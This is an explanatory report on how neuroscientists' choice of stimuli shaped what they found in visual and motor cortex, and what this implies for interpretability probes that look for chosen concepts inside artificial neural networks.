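# How neuroscientists chose their stimuli, and what this teaches about probing neural networks for chosen concepts

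## What is the streetlight problem, and what does neuroscience have to do with it?

The streetlight problem is that people who study a complicated system tend to find only what their chosen tests can reveal. Suppose a researcher suspects that a system represents property A. She presents inputs with A and inputs without it, and sees that the inside of the system reacts differently to the two groups. She concludes that the system represents A, but she would get the same result if it instead represented B, which happens to go along with A in her inputs, or if it represented A and a hundred other properties that she never tested.

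The name comes from an old joke. A policeman sees a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight and helps him look. After a few minutes the policeman asks whether he is sure he lost them here. The man says no, he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. The joke goes back at least to the 1920s, and Abraham Kaplan used it in writing about social science methodology in 1964, calling it "the principle of the drunkard's search". It fits research imperfectly, because the drunk finds nothing and knows he dropped his keys elsewhere. A researcher usually does find something under the light, and so has less reason to wonder what lies outside it.

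Neuroscientists have decades of experience with this. They showed animals stimuli picked in advance, such as spots and bars of light, and reported nerve cells that responded to them. Researchers now do something similar in interpretability, the study of what happens inside artificial neural networks (programs made of many simple connected units, whose settings come from training on examples). They look inside a network for a concept they already have in mind, such as "dog" or "deception". This approach came partly from neuroscience. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) point out in *Probing artificial neural networks* that neuroscientists were training models to read properties out of brain activity in the early 2000s, and that several machine-learning groups took up the idea around 2016. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, also see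 researchers who studied vision networks as having repeated much of the history of neuroscience, which began with single cells that responded to an oriented bar or a face and only later turned to whole populations of cells.

### From spikes to a tuning curve

A neuron signals to other cells with spikes, which are electrical pulses lasting about a thousandth of a second. One spike of a given cell looks much like the next, so experimenters mostly count them. To record spikes, an experimenter lowers a thin electrode into the tissue near the cell and amplifies the voltage. An electrode often picks up several cells at once, so software assigns each spike to a cell by its shape (spike sorting). Experimenters can also record activity optically. Li (2025) used a microscope to follow calcium signals, which rise when a cell is active, in 3,414 neurons of the mouse midbrain (*Characterize neuronal responses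 to natural movies in the mouse superior colliculus*).

A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it fires divided by the time over which the experimenter counted them. Experimenters often count for as long as the stimulus is shown, as in *Relating the Structure of Noise Correlations in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*. *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) defines a tuning curve as a plot of a neuron's average firing rate against some parameter of the stimulus.

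Here is an invented example. An experimenter records one cell in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. She shows a bright bar at eight orientations, five times each, for one second at a time. With the bar at 45 degrees she counts 17, 24, 19, 22 and 18 spikes, an average of 20 per second. The full set of averages is this:

| Orientation of the bar (degrees) | 0 | 22.5 | 45 | 67.5 | 90 | 112.5 | 135 | 157.5 |
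|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average firing rate (spikes per second) | 4 | 12 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The numbers are rounded values of a bell-shaped curve:

$$r(\theta) = 1 + 19\,e^{2(\cos 2(\theta - 45^\circ) - 1)}$$

The shape, the baseline of 1 and the peak of 20 come from the simulated cells in *Understanding multivariate brain activity*, which resemble real cells in the primate visual cortex. The experimenter would say that the cell is tuned to orientation and that its preferred orientation is 45 degrees.

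The experimenter chose the values in the top row, and the cell produced the firing rates in the bottom row. With the software described in *Integrated open-source software for multiscale electrophysiology*, for example, the user selects the neuron and the time window and arranges the conditions along the horizontal axis by hand. The bar also had a colour, a length, a brightness and a position, but our experimenter held these fixed, so her curve doesn't show how they affect the cell's firing. It also doesn't show why the same bar drew 17 spikes once and 24 another time. Some of that variation is noise, but *Unsupervised approach to decomposing neural tuning variability* lists other influences on tuning besides the variable selected beforehand, including the stimulus's contrast, what the animal saw just before, its movements and its brain state.

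Even along the one axis the experimenter varied, the meaning of the curve is open to dispute. Most people would call this a 45-degree cell because its response peaks there, though the cell is a better guide to small differences in orientation on the flanks of the curve, where the slope is steeper. Turning the bar five degrees away from 45 lowers the rate by about half a spike per second, while turning it five degrees from 22.5 changes the rate by about two and a half. Butts and Goldman calculated which stimulus a neuron with a bell-shaped tuning curve encodes best, and found that the answer depends on how variable its responses are. In their model, the best-encoded stimuli lay 37 degrees to either side of the peak when noise was low, but at the peak itself when there was four times as much noise.

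### From activations to a probe

An artificial neural network consists of units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers and computes a new one, called its activation. The activation is the counterpart of a neuron's firing rate, but software can record it exactly, without an electrode. A layer of 1,000 units turns each picture into a list of 1,000 activations.

Researchers can plot tuning curves for units, and some have. The commoner tool is a probe, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define as a classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. The simplest kind is linear:

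$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *W* holds one weight per activation, *b* is a constant, and *g* converts the total into a prediction, such as the probability that the picture contains a dog. Training adjusts *W* and *b* until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible.

In an invented example, a researcher has 1,000 labelled pictures, half of them with a dog. She trains the probe on 800 and tests it on the other 200. (Testing on separate examples is standard; *What are They Thinking?* (2026), for instance, trains a probe for a single concept and then scores it on a test set.) The probe gets 184 of the 200 right, or 92 per cent, where guessing would get about 50 per cent. She concludes that this layer of the network represents dogs.

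Ivanova and colleagues cover brains and networks with one definition. There is a set of stimuli, a set of activations that the stimuli evoke, a set of target features, and a model that relates activations to features. They add that researchers define the features "independently from the system", and the streetlight problem enters exactly there. Orientation came from the experimenter, and "dog" came from whoever wrote the labels. Item by item, the two examples line up like this:

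| Brain | Artificial network |
|---|---|
| Recorded neuron | Unit |
| Firing rate | Activation |
| Stimulus set: bars at eight orientations | Labelled dataset: pictures with and without a dog |
| Variable on the axis: orientation | Concept: dog |
| Tuning curve with a peak at 45 degrees | Probe accuracy of 92 per cent |
| "This cell encodes orientation" | "This layer represents dogs" |

The match is not perfect. A tuning curve usually describes one cell, while a probe usually reads a whole layer. They also run in opposite directions. A tuning curve is a simple encoding model, meaning that it predicts the response from the stimulus; a probe works back from the response to a property of the stimulus, which neuroscientists call decoding. This matters for what a good score means. A decoder shows whether a feature is predictable from the activations, and it ignores every other source of variation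 in them, as Ivanova and colleagues explain. An encoding model gives a figure for explained variance, the share of the variation in a response that the feature predicts. A probe could therefore score 92 per cent on dogs even if dogs accounted for only one per cent of the variation in that layer. The accuracy figure alone gives no hint of the other 99. (Explained variance has its own blind spot, since it covers only the stimuli that somebody presented.)

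### Three errors under one name

People use the word "streetlight" for errors that are worth keeping apart.

The simplest of them is omission, in which the researcher misses what she did not test. The cell that fired 20 times a second to a bar at 45 degrees might fire 80 times a second to a curved edge, but an experimenter who showed it only straight bars would never find out. Methods that explain single units with labelled concepts have the same limit. According to *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), which presents one such method, a feature missing from the annotated dataset cannot appear in an explanation. Omission can also happen after the recording. Of the 675 units recorded for *Relating the Structure of Noise Correlations in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, the analysis kept the 457 that fitted an orientation curve well enough. That was reasonable for a study of preferred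 orientations, because a badly tuned cell hardly has one. But it left nearly a third of the sample out of the main results, so someone who knew only the orientation curves would think the cells in that piece of cortex were better tuned to orientation than they were.

Mislabelling happens when researchers give a real response the wrong name. If most of the dogs in a dataset stand on grass and most of the other pictures come from indoors, a probe for dogs may be detecting grass. Barez and colleagues give an example from language: how common a word is correlates with its part of speech, so a probe for nouns and verbs can do well by relying on word frequency. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, think this is normal. They argue that accuracy alone is an unreliable sign that a probe has captured the intended concept, and that probes are prone to pick up correlated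 properties instead. Researchers can mislabel single units too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) cites work on BERT, a language model from Google, in which some units seemed to have a clear meaning because of the one dataset that the researchers had run through the model. And in a study that treated a microprocessor as if it were a brain, a transistor's voltage correlated with an action in a video game. *Neurophysiology practice and the complexity of sensory cortex* explains that it would be a mistake to conclude that the transistor's role was to encode that action.

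Researchers can also find the right property, name it correctly, and still wrongly assume that the system uses it. Nearly everything an animal sees has to pass through the retina, so a powerful enough decoder could in principle recover "dog" from retinal activity, but nobody infers from this that the retina recognises dogs. Hu and colleagues report that experimenters can decode an object's category from activity in many areas of the human visual system, but that only some of these areas have activity that predicts how people categorise what they see. As the neuroscientists Kriegeskorte and Douglas write, quoted in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), "Decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation". Artificial networks can likewise carry leftover information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

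These errors need different remedies. A researcher can correct omission only by presenting other things. To correct mislabelling, she has to present inputs for which the rival names predict different responses, such as dogs on carpets and lawns without dogs. To learn whether the system uses a property, she has to interfere with it, for example by removing the information from the activations and checking whether the output changes. Extra pictures alone would not show whether the property is used, and removing "dog" from a layer would not reveal a feature that nobody had thought of. The rest of this report is mainly about omission and mislabelling, which both come from the choice of stimuli. They often occur together. For example, "45-degree cell" is a poor name for our neuron largely because nobody showed it the curved edge.

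### Why nobody can test everything

In theory, experimenters could avoid being misled by their choice of stimuli by showing the neuron every possible stimulus and recording every response. Li worked out what this would take for a tiny screen of 10 by 10 pixels, each with 10 possible levels of grey. Such a screen can show 10^100 different images, which is 10^20 times the estimated number of atoms in the universe. An experimenter who showed ten images a second without a break for a century would get through about 30 billion (3 × 10^10) of them. For an ordinary colour monitor of 600 by 800 pixels, the number of possible still images has about three and a half million digits.

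There are also too many possible texts to test them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces has about 10^94 possible inputs that are twenty pieces long. A computer can run through inputs far faster than an animal can look at pictures, but it could still test only a tiny fraction of these.

An experimenter can reasonably leave out almost all of those 10^100 images, because they are grey speckle that no animal will ever meet, but that choice rests on a belief about which images matter to the cell. Every finding about a neuron depends on a belief of this kind, because the experimenter has responses to only a few stimuli and has to assume that the rest are similar in the relevant way. When she goes from "this cell fired most to a 45-degree bar on my screen" to "this cell signals 45-degree edges", she assumes that the tuning will hold for edges of real objects, in colour,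 with other things around them. *Neurophysiology practice and the complexity of sensory cortex* treats such assumptions as unavoidable, and recommends that neurophysiologists check them before relying on them.

A very small set of stimuli sometimes works well. Li describes a study in which researchers showed just four visual stimuli to the retina and grouped its output cells by their responses. They recovered types that anatomists and molecular biologists already knew, along with some new ones. But an experimenter cannot tell from the responses alone whether she chose good stimuli, and for a long time vision researchers used only a few. Li gives the examples of flashing spots for the retina and moving bars for the visual cortex.

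## How did vision researchers choose their stimuli, and what did they miss?

Vision researchers inherited their first stimuli from work on the retina. In the early 1950s Stephen Kuffler, at Johns Hopkins Hospital, moved a small spot of light around a cat's retina while recording from ganglion cells, whose fibres carry visual signals to the brain. He was mapping each cell's receptive field, the region and pattern of light that affects its firing. The fields had a centre and a surround with opposite effects. Light in the centre made an "on-centre" cell fire more, and light in the surround made it fire less. An "off-centre" cell did the reverse. In 1957 Kuffler and two colleagues showed that ganglion cells are less sensitive to light spread over the whole retina than to a spot that just fills the centre.

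Spots also had a mathematical attraction, which Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, sets out. Suppose a cell is linear, meaning that its response to two stimuli shown together is the sum of its responses to each alone. On the 10-by-10-pixel screen from the last section, its response is then a weighted sum:

$$r = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_{100}\, s_{100}$$

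Here *s* is the brightness of each pixel relative to a grey background, and *w* is the weight the cell gives it. An experimenter who flashes the pixels one at a time learns all the weights, and from 100 measurements she can predict the response to all 10^100 images. Gratings, striped patterns whose brightness rises and falls smoothly, can also reveal the weights. They are more practical because a tiny, brief spot may have to be very bright to get a measurable response, and linearity tends to fail for strong stimuli. In their 2005 review *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, Carandini, Demb and colleagues call this weighted sum the standard model of early vision until the 1990s.

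So there was good reason to use spots and gratings if the cells were roughly linear, but many cells in the cortex are not.

### A glass slide, a frog and a hand

In 1958 David Hubel joined Torsten Wiesel, who was already working in Kuffler's laboratory, and they set out to apply Kuffler's method to the brain. Physiologists knew very little about single cells in the cortex. As Wurtz (2009) recalls, they usually recorded visual activity from the human scalp or from the surface of a cat's cortex. Hubel's Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* (1981), describes the plan as a simple extension of Kuffler's work, in which they would map receptive fields with small spots and look for any further processing. Their equipment was also suited to spots. They had an ophthalmoscope adapted for retinal experiments, into which they slid metal plates with holes to make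 bright spots, or a piece of glass with a black dot glued on to make a dark one.

For about a month, the cortical cells did not respond to spots or rings. Then Hubel and Wiesel got an unusually stable nine-hour recording of one cell. It did not respond for the first three or four hours, then gave some vague and inconsistent responses. As they were inserting the glass slide with the black dot, the cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it fired only when that line lay within a narrow range of orientations.

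The experimenters had shown some imagination in choosing stimuli. According to Scientific American, they had already tried their own faces and pictures of glamorous models. But they had no reason to try a line at one angle after another until they saw what happened with the slide.

Hubel and Wiesel then spent months worrying that they had found an optical artefact, like the rays that appear around street lights when people squint. They were persuaded otherwise when they recorded several cells one after another in the same pass of the electrode and found different preferred orientations, which a flaw in the optics would not easily produce. Once they knew to look for lines, they could map some cells with Kuffler's methods after all, and they called these simple cells. A simple cell has excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side, with straight borders between them. Complex cells were harder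 to map because a line at the right angle can excite them almost anywhere in their field. Hubel says that the properties of complex cells don't follow in a single logical step from those of the cells that feed the cortex.

Bars also missed some cells, according to the same lecture. Perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of cells in the cat's or monkey's primary visual cortex (V1) respond best to a line of limited length, and some of these do not respond at all to a very long line. Some monkey cells may respond to red lines but not to white ones. An experimenter who used only long white bars would have dismissed some of these cells as unresponsive. Hubel and Wiesel also recorded three early cells together that had the same preferred orientation, but realised only later that this implied neighbouring cells in the cortex tend to share a preference.

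In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin and three colleagues instead based their stimuli on what a frog has to do, which is to catch insects and avoid being eaten. They put the frog inside a hemisphere, moved small objects across its inner surface with magnets, and recorded from fibres of the optic nerve. They also used a colour photograph of a frog's habitat as a background. One group of fibres fired when a small dark object moved into the receptive field. These fibres stayed silent when the whole photograph moved, but fired when a fly-sized object moved across it. The researchers were tempted to call them "bug perceivers". The find was deliberate, and it is a good argument for thinking about an animal's life before choosing a stimulus. But the name went further than the evidence, since the fibres also fired for a small dark disc.

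The other famous accident happened in inferotemporal cortex, a region of the monkey's brain important for recognising objects. Charles Gross, Carlos Rocha-Miranda and David Bender had failed to get a cell there to respond to any of their light stimuli. One of them waved a hand in front of the screen, and the cell fired vigorously. They spent the next twelve hours testing paper cut-outs, as they recounted in 1972. The cell responded more strongly the more a cut-out looked, to the experimenters, like the shadow of a monkey's hand, and no simple physical measure of the cut-outs explained the ranking.

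In both cases, the experimenters accidentally showed a cell something outside the planned stimulus set. They then tested the cell systematically by varying the line's angle or the outline of the cut-out. But such an accident helps only if the experimenter is still recording from a cell that seems to do nothing. Nobody knows how many other cells experimenters gave up on because no similar accident revealed what those cells responded to.

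### Four descriptions of V4

V4 is an area of the monkey's visual cortex between V1 and inferotemporal cortex. Since the 1970s, different groups have described its cells as selective for colour, curved gratings, the curvature of outlines and texture. Each group reported selectivity for the kind of stimulus it had presented.

Researchers could not have solved the problem of choosing stimuli by using a neutral one, such as random visual noise, which favours no shape or colour. Victor notes that noise works well for retinal cells and for V1 cells with fairly simple properties. In V4 it misses important parts of what cells respond to, because a V4 cell may respond to only a few kinds of pattern, and a noise sequence will almost never contain any of them.

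In his first report, in 1973, Semir Zeki presented lights of different wavelengths and described practically every V4 cell he had recorded as colour-coded. Stanley Schein and two colleagues repeated the experiment in 1982 and put the share at about a fifth. The estimates differ partly because the two groups used different criteria for colour selectivity. Electrode position also matters. Later imaging by Bevil Conway and colleagues (2007) showed that colour-selective cells in this part of the brain gather in patches a few millimetres across, so one electrode track can pass through many of them and another through hardly any.

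Jack Gallant, Jochen Braun and David Van Essen took their stimuli from mathematics. In 1993 they tested 118 cells in visual area V4 with gratings of straight parallel stripes, polar gratings (rings and spokes), and hyperbolic gratings, whose stripes bend away from one another around a central cross. Sixteen per cent of the cells responded significantly more to the polar or hyperbolic gratings than to the straight ones, and 8 per cent preferred the straight ones. The other 90 or so cells showed no significant preference. The finding was real, but the summary "V4 cells prefer curved gratings" would be true of only about one in six of the cells tested.

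Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor thought the brain might build shapes out of pieces of outline. In 1999 they showed 152 cells a large set of angles and curves. Most of the cells responded better to these than to edges or bars, and about a third were systematically tuned to them. In 2001 they recorded from 109 cells while showing 366 closed shapes, whose outlines combined bulges and dents in different arrangements. Many cells responded to a particular curvature at a particular place on the outline, such as a sharp bulge at the lower left, whatever the rest of the shape looked like.

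Gouki Okazawa, Satohiro Tajima and Hidehiko Komatsu (2015) used patches of texture with no outline. They synthesised the patches from statistics measured in photographs, and used each cell's responses to guide which patches they showed next. They reported that many V4 cells responded to particular combinations of these statistics. Because they searched for textures that drove each cell well, their results are hard to compare with the share of cells found to respond in a study that used a fixed set of stimuli.

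These four accounts conflict only if each is a claim about what V4 cells are *for*. A cell that responds to red bulges would look colour-selective to Zeki and curvature-selective to Pasupathy and Connor, and both would be right. Some of the labels probably also overlap, because a ring-shaped grating is full of curved lines, and a cell tuned to curvature should tend to prefer it to straight stripes. Gallant's 16 per cent may therefore include cells that Pasupathy and Connor would have counted in their third. Because the groups may overlap, we can't add up the shares to find how much of V4 none of these accounts cover.

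Stephen David, Benjamin Hayden and Gallant tried in 2006 to replace several of these descriptions with one. They modelled each cell by the mix of orientations and stripe widths it responds to, anywhere in its receptive field, and argued that this could explain the results for both gratings and curved outlines. Rotating a shape by 180 degrees doesn't change the orientations and stripe widths it contains, so the model predicts the same response to a shape with a bulge at the lower left and to its rotated version. Timothy Oleskiw, Pasupathy and Wyeth Bair reanalysed the earlier shape recordings in 2014 and found that cells often distinguish the two. The curvature description also explained significantly more of the variance in those recordings, though the 2006 model suited a subset of cells. The better fit is only limited evidence for the curvature description, because the recordings used shapes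 that Pasupathy and Connor had designed to vary in curvature.

A better way to compare two descriptions is to test both properties in the same cells, as Taekjun Kim, Bair and Pasupathy (2019) did for shape and texture. They found that V4 cells formed a continuum, from those tuned strongly to the curvature of outlines to those tuned strongly to texture. In cells tuned to both, the two tunings were largely independent, and texture tuning appeared about 30 milliseconds later. So the shape and texture accounts both describe something in V4, but how well each fits varies from cell to cell. The earlier experiments could not have shown this variation because each had changed only one of the two properties.

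### The other 85 per cent

The description of V1 was much more settled than that of V4, but Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued that scientists had explained only a small part of V1. They made this argument in a book chapter, *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, and revised it in *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005). Olshausen's slides of the same title as the chapter list five problems: biased sampling of cells, biased stimuli, biased theories, neglect of context, and poor prediction of responses to natural scenes.

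The sampling problem starts when an experimenter lowers an electrode until she hears a cell firing. She is most likely to notice and keep a cell that has large spikes, fires often and responds to her test stimulus. Olshausen estimates that experimenters miss 5 to 10 per cent of cells because the spikes are small, another 5 to 10 per cent because the cells seem unresponsive, and 50 to 60 per cent because the cells fire too rarely. If these groups don't overlap, they make up 60 to 80 per cent of all cells. Olshausen considers 40 per cent a generous estimate of the share that experimenters have adequately sampled.

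The large figure for rarely firing cells comes from a model, in which firing rates across the population follow an exponential distribution. The share of cells that fire faster than some threshold *T* is then

$$e^{-T/\mu}$$

where μ is the average rate. If the true average is one spike per second and experimenters overlook every cell slower than that, they keep 37 per cent of the cells. The ones they keep average two spikes per second, twice the true figure, so the recordings themselves would suggest a livelier cortex than the real one. This is plausible, but the threshold and the average are both assumptions.

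Olshausen objects to the field's reliance on spots, bars and gratings. Real images come from surfaces that reflect light and partly hide one another, whereas an isolated bar has nothing around it. He cites an experiment by James Knierim and David Van Essen (1992) in which a textured background reduced the responses of 122 V1 cells by 34 per cent on average. He also asks whether Hubel and Wiesel's categories of cell are real or result from stimulating cells with bars. Hubel had doubts about one category himself. By 1981 he found "hypercomplex", his old name for cells that prefer short lines, awkward when the cells were otherwise simple.

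The "85%" is the product of two estimates. Experimenters had characterised about 40 per cent of the cells, and for those cells the standard models explained about 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in responses to natural scenes:

$$0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12 \qquad\qquad 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$$

That leaves 84 to 88 per cent unexplained. The second estimate was, if anything, too favourable to the models. Olshausen cites work by David, Vinje and Gallant that explained 20 to 30 per cent of the variance. In his collaboration with Charles Gray's laboratory, the correlation between predicted and actual responses of cat V1 cells to film clips was usually well below 0.5, which means the predictions explained less than a quarter of the variance.

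The multiplication assumes that the models explain nothing about the unsampled cells. If those cells behaved like the recorded ones, the unexplained share would be 60 to 70 per cent. If experimenters had sampled only 20 per cent of cells, at the pessimistic end of Olshausen's ranges, it would be over 90 per cent. The estimate also equates "function" with variance in firing, although a cell's firing could vary for reasons that have little to do with vision. Olshausen cites a finding that ongoing activity in the surrounding population can account for 80 per cent of the variance in a V1 cell's response. So 85 per cent roughly estimates how much the standard models left out, but it is a poor measure of how much of V1's function is unknown.

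Olshausen's colleagues took the challenge seriously, but not all of them shared his pessimism. He was one of the eight scientists who wrote the review by Carandini and colleagues, which adopts much the same test. Under that test, scientists can claim to know what the visual system does once they can predict its responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones. The review is more hopeful that weighted-sum models can pass with added mechanisms for things like contrast, but leaves open whether something more fundamental is missing. One of its examples shows how much a model's score depends on the stimulus set. A simple model predicted 81 per cent of the variance in a guinea-pig retinal cell's response to flickering light, but according to the review, the model's performance would drop quickly if almost any aspect of the light changed.

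### What later recordings found

Later evidence supports the sampling half of the argument well, at least in direction. Koster and Olshausen (2013), in *Testing our conceptual understanding of V1 function*, recorded V1 cells in all layers of the cortex at once, tried to avoid favouring busy or responsive ones, and described a picture substantially different from the textbook's. A large survey of mouse visual cortex by the Allen Institute for Brain Science also supports it. Its researchers already knew that the area contained variable, less specific cells but were surprised that such cells dominate, as Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought* reports. Mouse vision is much coarser than monkey vision, so the proportion may not carry over to monkeys.

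Whether a cell counts as responsive depends partly on what the experimenter shows it. Balla, Nabbefeld and colleagues (2025), in *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception*, showed mice drifting textures that contained either a narrow range of orientations, about 5 degrees wide, or a broad one of 45 degrees. In a typical session, 11 per cent of V1 cells responded to the narrow texture and 21 per cent to the broad one. Cells that responded to every version also responded more strongly to the broad one, so the difference can't be fully explained by the broad texture including more cells' preferred orientations. The researchers traced much of the effect to weaker suppression from the area around each receptive field. Widening the range of stripe widths, by contrast, made no significant difference. An experimenter who used only narrow gratings would have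 classed about half of the cells that responded to the broad texture as unresponsive, and could not have detected the error from her own data.

A more varied set of chosen patterns can reveal more but still fail to drive some cells. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* (2019) analyses recordings from 2,121 V1 cells in two monkeys that viewed bars, curves, corners, crosses and combinations of these. The experimenters had designed the set to test whether many V1 cells are selective for complex patterns as well as for orientation. The analysis excluded a third of the cells because too few of the patterns drove them. Most of the excluded cells responded weakly to every pattern, so sharp tuning to one or two patterns was not the usual reason.

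Models have also improved. Santiago Cadena and colleagues reported in 2019 that models based on deep neural networks predicted about half of the explainable variance in monkey V1 responses to natural images. Explainable variance excludes variation between repeated showings of the same image, so this figure cannot be compared directly with Olshausen's 30 to 40 per cent.

### What the bars got right

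Experimenters have still found orientation tuning with methods that share few of the original experiment's weaknesses. Optical imaging of the cortical surface shows neighboring patches that respond to different orientations. Experiments with random noise also recover elongated, tilted receptive fields in many V1 cells, even though the experimenters put no lines into the noise. This is strong evidence that the tuning was not an artifact of using bars as stimuli.

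Theory offers support as well. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008) note that many statistical models of natural images produce filters tuned to orientation. One is independent component analysis, which breaks images down into parts that are as statistically independent as possible. Nobody designs these models to detect edges. This fits the idea that a visual system adapted to ordinary scenes would develop orientation-tuned cells. It doesn't prove it, because simpler methods that only remove correlations between pairs of pixels don't produce oriented filters, and Eichhorn and colleagues treat it as an open question how much is gained by removing more than those correlations.

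Artificial stimuli can even recover much of the grouping of cells found with natural ones. In the mouse midbrain, Li sorted cells into 16 groups by their responses to natural movies and compared these groups with types that he and a colleague had defined earlier using artificial stimuli. The two classifications were strongly related. In 11 of the 16 groups, more than half of the cells came from just five of the earlier types. The match was far from one-to-one, partly because cells with receptive fields on different parts of the screen were exposed to different parts of the film.

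## Why can a neuron look tuned to almost any variable that is tested?

Neurophysiologists have given even more labels to cells in motor cortex, the strip of the brain that sends commands for voluntary movement to the spinal cord, than to cells in V4. In the 1960s Edward Evarts related the firing of motor cortex cells to the force a monkey exerted. Other researchers later reported cells tuned to the hand's position, velocity, acceleration or direction, to the target's location and distance, to joint angles, and to the order of movements in a sequence. W. Thomas Thach wrote in 1978 that "all types of neuron that were looked for were found, in nearly equal numbers".

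Simple algebra shows that one ordinary cell can pass tests for many variables, even when the recordings are accurate and the statistics are sound. Motor cortex might still contain a specialized cell for each variable.

### Tuning to two dimensions out of a hundred

Suppose a cell responds with a weighted sum, like the linear cells in the last section, and its input can vary in *n* independent ways:

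$$r = b + w \cdot x = b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n$$

An experimenter varies *x* along *k* of these dimensions and holds the rest fixed. Suppose also that her choice has nothing to do with this particular cell, so that the list of weights *w*, seen as an arrow in *n*-dimensional space, points in a random direction relative to the dimensions she picked. The squared length of the arrow is the sum of the squared weights. Since no dimension is special, each one contributes on average 1/*n* of that total, and her *k* dimensions contribute

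$$E\left[\frac{w_1^2 + \dots + w_k^2}{w_1^2 + \dots + w_n^2}\right] = \frac{k}{n}$$

If an experimenter varies two dimensions out of 100, those two account on average for 2 per cent of the variance that the cell's noise-free response would have if all 100 varied equally and independently.

The share varies from cell to cell, but not enough to solve her problem. For two dimensions out of 100, the probability that a cell's share is larger than *q* is (1 − *q*)^49. About 95 per cent of cells are therefore at least slightly tuned to her two dimensions, with a share above 0.1 per cent, but fewer than 1 per cent are tuned strongly enough to have a share above 10 per cent.

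With enough repeats she will detect the slight tuning. Suppose the whole arrow has a length of 10 spikes per second per unit of *x*. A cell with a 2 per cent share then has a component of length √2, or about 1.4, in her plane. As she moves the stimulus round a circle of radius 1, the cell's true firing rate rises and falls by 1.4 spikes per second around its mean. If the rate also varies randomly from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 5, testing eight positions with five repeats each gives her about a one in five chance of a significant result (at the 5 per cent level). With fifty repeats each, the chance is more than nine in ten.

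She can then correctly report that the cell is significantly tuned. The tuning explains only about 4 per cent of the variance from one trial to the next, but it will look much stronger in her graph because averaging fifty repeats removes most of the noise.

The ratio *k*/*n* is useful as a baseline, the amount of tuning to expect for a variable with no special connection to the cell. The 2 per cent is not an estimate for any real cell, because experimenters don't choose their dimensions at random and nobody knows what *n* is for a cell in motor cortex. If two dimensions out of 100 captured 60 per cent, that would be a real discovery, but the experimenter can't calculate the share without varying the other dimensions too.

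### Explaining a response with the wrong variable

A variable can also seem important when it has no influence on the cell at all. Suppose the response depends only on *y*, so that *R* = *a* + *cy*, but the experimenter measures *z*, which has a correlation of *r* with *y*. The best straight-line fit of *R* against *z* has a slope of *c* cov(*y*, *z*)/var(*z*), and it explains this share of the variance:

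$$\frac{c^2\,\mathrm{cov}(y,z)^2 / \mathrm{var}(z)}{c^2\,\mathrm{var}(y)} = r^2$$

If *y* and *z* have a correlation of 0.8, *z* explains 64 per cent of the variance even though it is the wrong variable. If the cell is noisy and *y* explains only half of the variance, *z* explains 32 per cent. More repeats don't help, because they only make the estimate of 64 per cent more precise. The experimenter needs a task in which *y* and *z* vary independently, so that their correlation is zero and *z* explains none of the variance.

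Experimenters can't easily vary the parameters of an arm movement independently, because the laws of physics link the hand's position, velocity and acceleration. Jacob Reimer and Nicholas Hatsopoulos describe such statistical dependencies between movement parameters as a fundamental problem in motor physiology.

The usual experiment makes the dependencies between movement variables particularly strong. In the "centre-out" task, a monkey moves a handle from the middle of a flat surface to one of eight lights arranged in a circle around it. *Compositionality in neural control* (2013) points out that the velocity direction, the initial acceleration direction and the target position all vary together in this task. When the target is on the right, the hand accelerates and then travels to the right. In the study's own experiments the monkeys scribbled instead, which weakened these dependencies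 without removing them.

Allowing for delays makes the problem worse. Cells in motor cortex tend to fire before the movement they help to produce, so researchers shift the record of firing earlier or later until it best matches the movement. Suppose a hand swings smoothly from side to side, completing a full cycle every 0.8 seconds. Its velocity follows the same curve as its position, but 200 milliseconds earlier. A cell that responded only to position would therefore look like a perfect velocity cell after a shift of 200 milliseconds. It would seem tuned to acceleration without any shift, because in this movement acceleration is always a mirror image of position.

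### Why so many tuning curves are cosines

The best-known description of motor cortex came from the centre-out task. In 1982 Apostolos Georgopoulos and three colleagues reported that many cells fired most for one direction of reaching and less and less as the direction turned away from it, in a curve close to a cosine. *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets* (Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz, 1988) extended the idea to three dimensions with 475 directionally tuned cells.

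A cosine looks like the signature of a cell that encodes direction. But it appears whenever a response is linear in any vector that lies in a plane. Take a hand moving at speed *s* in direction θ, so that its velocity is *v* = (*s* cos θ, *s* sin θ), and let the cell's weights form an arrow of length |*w*| pointing in direction θ*w*. Then

$$b + w \cdot v = b + |w|\,s\,(\cos\theta_w \cos\theta + \sin\theta_w \sin\theta) = b + |w|\,s\cos(\theta - \theta_w)$$

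With a baseline of 20 spikes per second, a weight of half a spike per second for each centimetre per second, and a speed of 20 centimetres per second, the cell fires at 30 spikes per second in its preferred direction, 10 in the opposite direction and 20 at right angles. The algebra would be the same if *v* were the force on the handle, the initial acceleration or the displacement of the hand instead of the velocity. In straight reaches from a central point, all four variables can give cosine tuning curves, often with the same peak. The assumption of linearity is also weak, because any smooth response is roughly linear over a small enough range of movements.

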